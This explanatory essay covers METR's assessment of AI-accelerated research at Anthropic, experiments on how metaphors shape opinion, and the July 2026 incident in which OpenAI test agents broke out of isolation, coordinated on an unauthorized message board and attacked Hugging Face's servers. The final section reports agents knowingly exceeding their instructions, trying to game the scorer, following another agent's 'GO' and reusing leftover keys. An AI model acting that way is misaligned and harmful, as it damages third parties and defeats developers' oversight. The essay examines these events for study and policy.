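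### What METR found inside Anthropic

Companies have published signs that AI is doing more of their research. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. The Epoch-style index and the 26% measure quite different things. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, but that the company's research isn't five times as fast, because writing code is only one of the things researchers wait for.

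The median researcher at OpenAI was using about $600 of AI a day by late August, up from almost nothing in February, according to a chart of OpenAI's figures discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). This suggests that the company finds AI useful for research, but it doesn't show how much research the company gets for the money.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them results for models it hadn't released and let them interview its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, it was 1.9 times.

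METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. Employees had estimated in casual polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little thought into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

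Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and make the risks worse. That argument is reasonable, but it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

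The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement. METR noted that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal pace.

Some of Naam's case was already out of date by then. He had argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, as the economist Noah Smith summarizes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looks only at released models can still more or less make that case, but that the unreleased ones make it untenable.

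If 1.9 were the final effect of the loop and AI were responsible for 80% of the gain, r would be about 0.4. But nobody knows whether it is final. Each time Fermi's colleague pulled out the rod, the counters sped up, and the team had to wait to see whether they would level off. Likewise, if progress doubles, it could settle there, with r near 0.5, or keep climbing, with r above 1.

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September, then 1.7 with its Haiku model, and METR estimated 1.9. The three figures come from different data, so they don't show that the pace rose by a quarter in six weeks. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Somebody would have to repeat the same measurement every few months to tell whether the speed-up is levelling off.

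Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company meets when AI speeds up its overall progress to twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it didn't think it had yet. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence doesn't yet show whether it compounds.

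### What could run short

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

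Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating their own work, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, people at the companies said they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail, and academics said companies have to impress investors. One student feared that colleagues would think him a crackpot for raising the subject. The 25 participants are not a representative sample, since 182 people received invitations and some took part because they had already written about self-improvement. They also spoke before the 2026 models existed.

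The obstacle they mentioned most often was computing power. An AI system may have a thousand ideas for a better model, but testing them takes the same scarce chips as everything else. Even a million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model.

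Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. If automated researchers invented algorithms that needed a hundred times more computing power than anyone had, the gains would be delayed until there were enough chips. Economists add that successive advances have been getting more expensive. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

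AI could also speed up part of the work and leave the rest untouched. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches fast and then needs people for the high ones, so anyone judging by its early pace would underestimate how long the harvest will take.

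Anyone who argues that a shortage will limit progress also has to show that nothing can replace the scarce resource. Better models might design smaller experiments, or predict results well enough to skip some. An AI company can also buy more chips as its models earn more. This creates a second feedback loop, but a slower one, because factories and power stations take years to build. METR's two researchers reviewed the possible bottlenecks and didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. METR's team at Anthropic saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

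Human time is a bottleneck that automation would remove. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that this "massive binding constraint" will disappear once models can judge their own answers. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

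The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a passage that Smith quotes, he argues that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 a model had solved one of the most famous open problems. He thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, in which persistence and many small steps can achieve a lot. The comparison may hold for making code run faster, where a program can check the result in seconds. It is more doubtful for a new way of training models, which may take months and a lot of money to test.

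### If intelligence is not one quantity

Good's argument and the growth equation both treat intelligence as a single number, but people and AI systems are good at some things and bad at others. An AI system can win mathematics competitions and still misjudge an ordinary office task, so a critic can fairly ask what it would mean for intelligence to double.

This objection applies to only part of the mathematics. An index that rises by 15 points every year grows linearly, while the exponential of the same index grows exponentially, so arguing about whether AI progress is "really" exponential makes little sense without naming the scale. But a quantity that becomes infinite at a certain date does so on both scales, and whether a loop sustains itself doesn't depend on the units either.

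The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research, not general intelligence, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow abilities could take off while broad ones improved at an ordinary pace. Mathematics, software and parts of chemistry might then advance very quickly, while the usual delays continued in hospitals and on building sites, where adoption is slow anyway.

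*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the strongest version of this objection. Reed argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without access to those problems, which come only from slow, laborious contact with the real world. An AI shut in a data centre could become superb at AI research and at passing tests, but it wouldn't learn to run a company or win an election. Reed considers this great news, because a system would have to spend a long time in public before it became superhuman at everything.

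An explosion limited to the abilities that improve fastest is less comforting if those abilities are dangerous. It is easy to check whether an AI has broken into a computer, so it can practise hacking in a data centre as it practises mathematics. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being good at everything. Rapid improvement in such skills alone would still give governments very little time to respond.

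Smith doubts that the intelligence explosion matters as much as people in San Francisco think because, he says, AI is improving so fast that it will look godlike by 2040 with or without one. If he is right about 2040, people need a way to control very capable AI in either case. But an explosion would give them less time to find one, which could rule out methods that take ten years to develop.

### Counters and control rods

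In autumn 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They accepted that limits on hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns might slow or prevent an explosion, InfoCom reports. But if one happened, they argued, a single organization could have the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models, and a small lead over its competitors could become decisive. They warned that once an explosion starts, it may be too late to act, according to the Israeli news site Srugim.

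Most of the researchers' recommendations resemble the way a nuclear reactor is monitored and controlled. Companies would have to report how much of their research is automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending, and auditors would work inside the companies. These measures would serve as the reactor's counters, while limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to interrupt the riskiest experiments would serve as its control rods. The researchers also want governments to make emergency plans in advance.

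Fermi had all of these. Besides the ordinary rods, he had one that would drop in automatically if the readings got too high, another hanging from a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and three men on a platform ready to pour a liquid over the pile. During the morning the automatic rod dropped in because somebody had set its trigger too low. Although Fermi believed he was racing Germany to build a bomb, he stopped for lunch, and the team finished the experiment in the afternoon.

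## Whether metaphors change what people think: the experiments

A misleading metaphor for AI does little harm if it doesn't change what people think. In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphors do much more than decorate speech. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* summarizes their theory in a strong form, in which metaphors determine how people think and act. Under this form, someone who hears cancer described as an enemy in a war would reason about it as an enemy.

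People who call AI a thief probably distrust it, but they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted it. To test whether a metaphor changes what people think, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different metaphors, keep everything else the same and compare their answers. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

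The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone asked about the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If the students reasoned about crime in the same way, the beast metaphor should make them favour police and prisons, and the virus metaphor should make them favour reforms such as improving schools and reducing poverty.

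It did, to some extent. Of the students who read about the beast, 74% suggested enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about the virus. A common measure of the size of such an effect is

w = √(χ²/N),

where N is the number of usable answers and χ² measures how far the results are from what we would expect if the metaphor made no difference. Here w is √(13.94/455), or about 0.17. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. In other words, about one answer in six depended on the metaphor, and most students in both groups wanted enforcement.

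In a second experiment, changing a single word seemed to be enough to change people's answers. The 253 participants read a report that differed only in whether its first sentence called crime a beast or a virus. Of those who read "beast", 71% suggested enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". In a third experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that used neither word. Which word they were given made no difference (64% and 65% suggested enforcement), so the word apparently has an effect only when it describes crime.

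The position of the metaphor also mattered. When the researchers asked people which part of Addison's problem they would investigate further, 40% of those who had read about the beast chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about the virus. When the metaphor came at the end of the report, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people understand what follows. For example, the statement that the city's defence systems have weakened has a different meaning in an animal attack than in an epidemic. If they are right, a speaker who uses the runaway train metaphor at the start of a talk on AI will influence the audience more than one who uses it at the end.

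Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same for everybody. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same two researchers, found that the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it afterwards.

They also reported that the metaphors shifted opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the experiments, while Republicans and other participants differed by only 8 points. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the parties hardly disagreed on the question. Republicans also gave the answer that matched their metaphor only 49% of the time, about what we would expect if the metaphor had no influence on them. But the two experiments included only 85 Republicans, so this is weak evidence that metaphors don't influence them.

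### A larger experiment finds no effect

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version. Without one, nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had made people favour enforcement more or the virus metaphor had made them favour it less. They also doubted that a single word had caused the effect, since the rest of the report was full of phrases that fitted a beast or a virus, such as "ravaging" and "regain its strength".

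They therefore added a version that described crime simply as a problem, and rewrote the report without the supporting phrases. Participants ranked five measures against crime. In two of the four experiments, they ranked them both before and after reading, so the researchers could see whether anyone had changed their mind.

The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each in the Netherlands or the United States, were too small to rule out a small effect. They had a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. In the fourth, which had 1,026 participants, 53% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

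The difference between the beast and virus metaphors was about two points, opposite to the expected direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from ten points in that opposite direction to five in the expected one, which is hard to reconcile with the difference of about 17 points in the original experiments.

Reading the report did seem to change people's minds, whichever version they got. American participants had an average of 0.75 enforcement measures among their top two choices before reading and 1.15 afterwards. For Dutch participants, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44. Part of this shift may have come from the questions, because the first asked about the country's ten biggest cities and the second about the city in the report. But if news of rising crime changes people's minds more than the metaphor that comes with it, news that AI agents had broken into a company might also change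 more minds than calling the agents a runaway train.

### How much is left of the effect

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that one of the five measures, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. They had people rate each measure from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 59 in 2011, so both teams had counted it as enforcement, but it scored 37 in 2014. They reported that the effect of the metaphor reappeared once they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, both in a new experiment with 526 people and in the data from Steen's largest experiment.

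This deserves some suspicion, because researchers who can reclassify an answer after seeing the results have more chances to find an effect. The 2011 score also came from only 35 people. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in another experiment, with 521 people, in which the only choices were more police patrols or better schools. This is better evidence because nobody disputes which of those is enforcement.

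They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", since it may sound less vivid and serious. This is a fair objection to the control group, but it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" gave such similar results in Steen's experiments, since both teams used those two words.

The metaphor probably has some effect on opinions about crime, but the effect is smaller than the first experiments suggested and depends on how people understand neighbourhood watch. Research on other subjects has also found a small effect. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found an average correlation with persuasion of about 0.07. That is roughly equivalent to 53 or 54 people in a hundred agreeing with a metaphorical message and 46 or 47 agreeing with a literal one. Steen's largest experiment had about 340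 people for each version, so it would have missed a true difference of seven points about half the time.

A later meta-analysis of experiments on political topics, by Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis (2019), found larger effects when the experiments varied a metaphorical concept, meaning the logic of the whole message, than when they varied a metaphorical word. For example, a politician who mentions "the AI race" once is using a metaphorical word, while one who spends a speech on who is ahead, who is catching up and what the loser forfeits is using the concept.

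On that evidence, Stuart Russell's plane that never lands should be more persuasive than a passing mention of a runaway train, because he works out what follows from being unable to land. But a worked-out comparison also contains an argument. Someone who hears about the plane may realize that people can't repair a system they can't switch off, a point that doesn't depend on the metaphor. To separate the metaphor's effect from the argument's, researchers would have to compare Russell's version with a plain statement of the same reasoning.

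### War, race and the name of a game

The experiment with the metaphors closest to those used for AI is about climate change. Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau (2017) had about 3,000 Americans read a short article on efforts to reduce carbon emissions. Different versions described these efforts as a war against climate change, a race against it or simply an issue. Participants who read the war version felt more urgency, saw more risk and were more willing to change their own behaviour than those who read the race version.

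So two metaphors that both suggest hurry can have different effects. Losing a race is usually much less dangerous than being in a war. But the experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, and many people who say they will drive less don't do it.

The race metaphor might have opposite effects on safety when it is applied to climate change and to AI. In a race against climate change, everybody is on the same side against warming, whereas in the AI race, companies and countries compete with each other. Urgency about the climate makes people want to do more about the danger, but urgency about the AI race may make them want to build the dangerous thing faster. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that calling AI development a race makes people complacent.

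A 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross may be a better guide to the AI race, although it didn't involve a race. They had people play a prisoner's dilemma, telling some that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. The rules and payoffs were identical, but only about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game.

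This effect is far bigger than the one in the crime experiments. In strict game theory, the name of a game shouldn't matter if cheating always leaves a player better off. But real players also care about being fair and about not being the only one who is, so their choice depends on what they expect the other person to do. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that a similar effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, so that the second knew what the first had done. This suggests that the name changes what people expect of each other more than what they want themselves.

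Critics of race rhetoric fear that talk of a race does the same to rival countries. The experiments make this more plausible, but they don't show that it happens between governments. Governments have months to decide, expert advisers and spies, while the players had a few minutes and only the game's name to guide them. The result from the sequential game is mildly encouraging because it implies that good information about what a rival is doing could cancel the effect of the word.

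### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of metaphors for AI itself, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people to supply a metaphor instead of giving them one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans, roughly 1,000 in each of the 12 months when they collected answers. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final set contained 11,790 metaphors.

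To sort the answers, the researchers used software that turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program found 50 groups, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers discussed these and merged them into 20, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. For example, the "synthesizer" group contains both answers about a chef combining ingredients and answers about stringing ideas together. Finally, they assigned many of the leftover answers to the nearest group, which raised the coverage to about 90%.

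They also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound. A language model replaced "AI" with a pronoun in sentences such as "AI is a teacher" and calculated whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it". On this measure, "friend" scores high and "library" scores low. Other software estimated how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem. During the study, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%.

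People's metaphors, together with the scores, accounted for 21% of the variation in how much they trusted AI and 18% of the variation in how willing they were to use it. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

These correlations have at least three possible explanations. Calling AI a thief might make people distrust it, distrust might make them call it a thief, or some other experience might cause both, as it could for an illustrator whose work a company has used without permission. Cheng and colleagues write that the metaphors "predict" trust, which in statistics means only that knowing a person's metaphor helps to guess their level of trust. One of their findings also counts against a simple causal story. Women were more likely than men to choose human-like metaphors, which go with higher trust, yet tend to trust AI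 less.

The rise in warmth over the period also has several possible explanations. By 2024 more people had used a chatbot, and chatbots had become better and friendlier, so the metaphors may have changed in response to the technology.

Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments to explain why metaphors matter. They say the experiments showed that describing crime as a virus made people endorse rehabilitation over punishment. That overstates the first experiment, in which 56% of the people who read the virus metaphor still wanted enforcement.

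The survey is also of limited use for studying plane, car and train metaphors because the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works. That question prompts people to describe an AI system, so even someone who thinks the industry is heading for a cliff might reasonably answer "a library". To collect metaphors for control, researchers would have to ask what the development of AI is like.

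Much milder wording than "god" or "thief" might also influence people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that grammar can contribute to this tendency. A phrase such as "ChatGPT says" makes the program the subject of a verb that normally belongs to a person, so readers may assume that somebody means what it says. The researchers present this as a possible influence and accept that it may not be a cause in its own right.

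### Counting arguments about runaway technology

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has had many AI researchers and executives as guests. The podcast shows what influential people say about losing control, which surveys of the public don't. A 2026 revision of the paper covers 493 episodes. Three language models from different companies extracted each guest's arguments about AI and broke them down into steps. Two people checked 200 of the results and found nothing the models had made up.

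One pattern on the pessimistic side is "Runaway technology outpaces human control", with 11 arguments from 10 speakers. In outline, they argue that technical power grows faster than human wisdom and oversight and reaches people who can't or won't use it safely, so accidents or abuse become more likely until a civilization may destroy itself. The pattern covers biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. Two similar patterns were about as common, with 10 arguments that AI will improve itself beyond human control and 9 that AI is advancing faster than safety work. The other side included 10 arguments that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future.

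The language models grouped arguments by their logic, so the figure of 11 isn't a count of metaphors. A guest could be in the group without ever having said "runaway", and one who compared AI to a runaway train in passing could be left out. Nobody measured what listeners thought before and after an episode, and the podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts.

The study is more useful for showing where metaphors could have an influence. It compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where they disagreed. About two-thirds of the disagreements were about causes or the future. Only 19% were about facts, although facts made up 39% of the arguments' content. Values also played a fairly small part.

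One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers fears of AI catastrophe exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Every metaphor for control implies answers to several questions, and two of them are close to these: what sets the speed, and whether anyone can stop safely.

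In the 2025 version, Truong and colleagues also found that speakers stated nearly all their factual claims but left about half of their causal claims unstated. A metaphor is a convenient way to leave a causal claim unstated. A guest who calls AI a train doesn't need to explain why nobody could stop it, and a listener who accepts the comparison may also accept the missing explanation. It would take an experiment to show whether listeners do this.

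### Metaphors in law

A comparison can matter in law and policy without changing anyone's general opinion. *AI Is Like…* (2023), a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons people make for AI, including a brain, a tool, a weapon and a pollutant. Maas sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how it relates to people, what it is for or what effects it has.

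The choice of metaphor can decide which legal rules apply. A court that treats a chatbot as a product will ask whether it was defective, while a court that treats it as an adviser may ask whether its advice was careless, and different people may have to pay. This can happen without changing how the judge feels about AI, so the small effects in the crime experiments are weak evidence of how much a metaphor can matter in court.

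Maas warned that policymakers who adopt a comparison without examining it may end up with rules that don't fit the technology. His review is a good catalogue of comparisons they might adopt, but it doesn't measure how often one changed a decision. That is hard to establish because politicians and lawyers often choose the comparison that supports what they already want, as a senator who opposes regulation might do by calling it a brake.

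### Testing the steering wheel

None of the experiments described here presented AI to participants as a plane, a car or a train, so they can't show whether those metaphors change what people think. They do provide most of what researchers would need to test that.

A good first experiment would test Geoffrey Hinton's car metaphor, because he believes it matters whether people think of regulation as a steering wheel or a brake. Researchers could give everyone the same report on AI and vary only the beginning. One group would read that AI is a car with no steering wheel, a second that it is a car with no brakes, and a third that no law controls how companies develop AI. All three groups would then choose between a temporary halt to development and rules about what companies may build. If Hinton is right, more people in the first group than in the second should choose the rules.

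The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. An effect as big as that of the one-word beast, 71% against 54%, would take only about 120 people per group. A difference of seven points, such as 57% against 50%, would take about 800. The researchers should also settle in advance which answers count as steering and which as braking, since a dispute over neighbourhood watch was enough to confuse the research on crime. Many people might see mandatory safety tests as both.

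Asking the people in the crime experiments again a month later would be useful. They answered within minutes of reading a single metaphor, and they heard no one disagree with it. Legislators who hear Hinton's speech will also hear from people who call regulation a brake, and they may not vote until the following year.

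## One incident described through each metaphor

The experiments on metaphors used invented cities and simple games. We can also compare each AI metaphor with a real event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, to see what the metaphor leaves out. OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts of the attack in August.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computers. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent receives a program and must exploit a particular flaw in it and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the flaw named in the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

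OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep offline and apart from one another. Some of them reached each other and the internet by exploiting flaws in a service that supplied them with software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

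The agents had almost nothing to gain by attacking Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the right flaw. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

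The attack began on 11 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security software raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own network. Staff began stopping the tests, and a day later they found the connection to Hugging Face. By 25 July they had shut down the research model.

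OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June another alert led to the ExploitGym tests being examined by security staff, who advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service and it crashed. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents set up a new message board.

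OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The first description suggests stronger containment, and the second suggests training the models differently. Metaphors can likewise lead people to favor one remedy over another.

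### The broom

In the Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open* (2026), a South African columnist compared the agents to the enchanted mops and buckets in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The comparison fits the agents' persistence well, since they had the right flags within hours but carried on for days, like a broom that keeps fetching water after the basin is full. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* similarly describes the attack as "obedience, not rebellion".

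But many of the agents knowingly went beyond their instructions. They had been told to use only the named flaw, and they wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" on the message board, which the first treated as permission. Others refused to take part. Goethe's broom, by contrast, never refuses an order or takes one from another broom. The reasoning that METR quotes shows that many of the agents knew they were cheating, although the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said in August, "They didn’t know they’re cheating", according to Egan in *Godfather of AI*.

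Someone who thinks of the broom will want clear instructions and a reliable way to stop. OpenAI has done part of this by rewarding models in training for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. It could also remove the impossible tasks, but it would have to distinguish them from very hard ones, which show what a new model can do.

### The plane

The image of a pilotless plane fits the days after 13 July, when Hugging Face had already shut the agents out but OpenAI didn't yet know that they had attacked anyone. Hugging Face was a bystander that had not agreed to the risk, like the young man in Belgium whose house the empty MiG hit.

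The image is misleading about June, though, because people were in the cockpit and had looked at the instruments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. A better comparison is the crew of Flight 522, who heard an alarm and mistook it for another. A plane also can't stop in mid-air, whereas OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time without hurting anyone.

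The remedy is to have someone watching who can take over in time. OpenAI uses software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

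Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds, or about 80 in half an hour. With a day's warning, a response within 30 minutes would have been soon enough in July, but it might not be if the alert came after the agents had broken in.

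An alert also has to lead to action. California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that in another escape, on 20 September, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. No court has tested this claim.

### The car

In the car metaphor, the safeguards are a steering wheel that OpenAI already had but hadn't fitted to this car. In the company's later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. Those safeguards could probably have prevented most of the damage, which supports Geoffrey Hinton's view that steering matters.

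But OpenAI left some safeguards off on purpose to measure the most its models could do. The remedy is therefore better steering and, for tests like these, something like the aircraft maker's hangar. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation and monitoring of the models' reasoning during these tests.

The car metaphor also suggests one driver and one vehicle. A developer could give every agent good steering and still have an accident if the developer didn't consider what the agents might do together.

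### The train

The train metaphor fits in one respect. A train follows rails that somebody laid earlier, and the research model had learned some of its habits in May and June. During a training run that contributed to the model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computers became more common, and some earned rewards. Agents that should have been working separately also messaged each other more often. OpenAI wiped the message board in July, but that didn't remove the habit of building one.

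The image also fits how easily the tests resumed after a serious break-in. But it gets the most important point wrong, because OpenAI could stop these agents and did so within days of deciding to. It then paused some of its training for longer. The people who let the tests continue in June had misjudged the danger, but they could still have stopped the tests.

Someone who thinks of a train that nobody can stop may conclude that nothing could have been done. If they think of the switches on the line instead, they will look at training, when developers can still change a model's habits before it has access to other people's computers.

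### The race

In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Nathan Gardels discusses the attack as part of a race between companies. He draws on an interview with Stuart Russell, who said people at AI companies tell him they aren't really working on the problem of control because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. One chief executive told Russell that governments would act effectively only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

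Competition may explain why companies build such capable models so quickly. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which suggests that the cause was not unique to OpenAI. But companies that use similar training methods might have similar accidents even if they weren't competing.

OpenAI didn't explain in its report why it restarted the tests so soon, and METR didn't investigate how OpenAI handled the incident, so blaming competition is a guess. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI was never going to release, so it wasn't part of the race to sell a better product, though Gardels wrote that OpenAI's "latest frontier model went rogue".

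The agents themselves weren't racing each other either. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Describing the incident as a race suggests that companies should agree to slow down. Such an agreement could have given staff more time to investigate the warnings in June, but it would not by itself have isolated the agents from each other.

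### The chain reaction

The *Sunday Times* column also uses the phrase "chain reaction", which fits the way the attack spread, because each discovery made the next one easier. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. On 11 July one agent discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced and posted it, and hundreds more abandoned what they were doing to join in.

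Unlike neutrons, the agents didn't produce more agents. OpenAI supplied the fuel, probably without anyone there realizing it, by launching new batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents found the board. The attack on Hugging Face faded when a large number of runs ended on 12 July, though part of the reason was that the agents had learned little about the scorer.

This image suggests keeping agents apart, counting the messages between them much as Fermi counted neutrons, and checking what remains after shutting a reaction down. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of OpenAI's software service.

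### The images compared

The table gives each image's usual answers to the five questions. The last row gives the answers for the incident itself.

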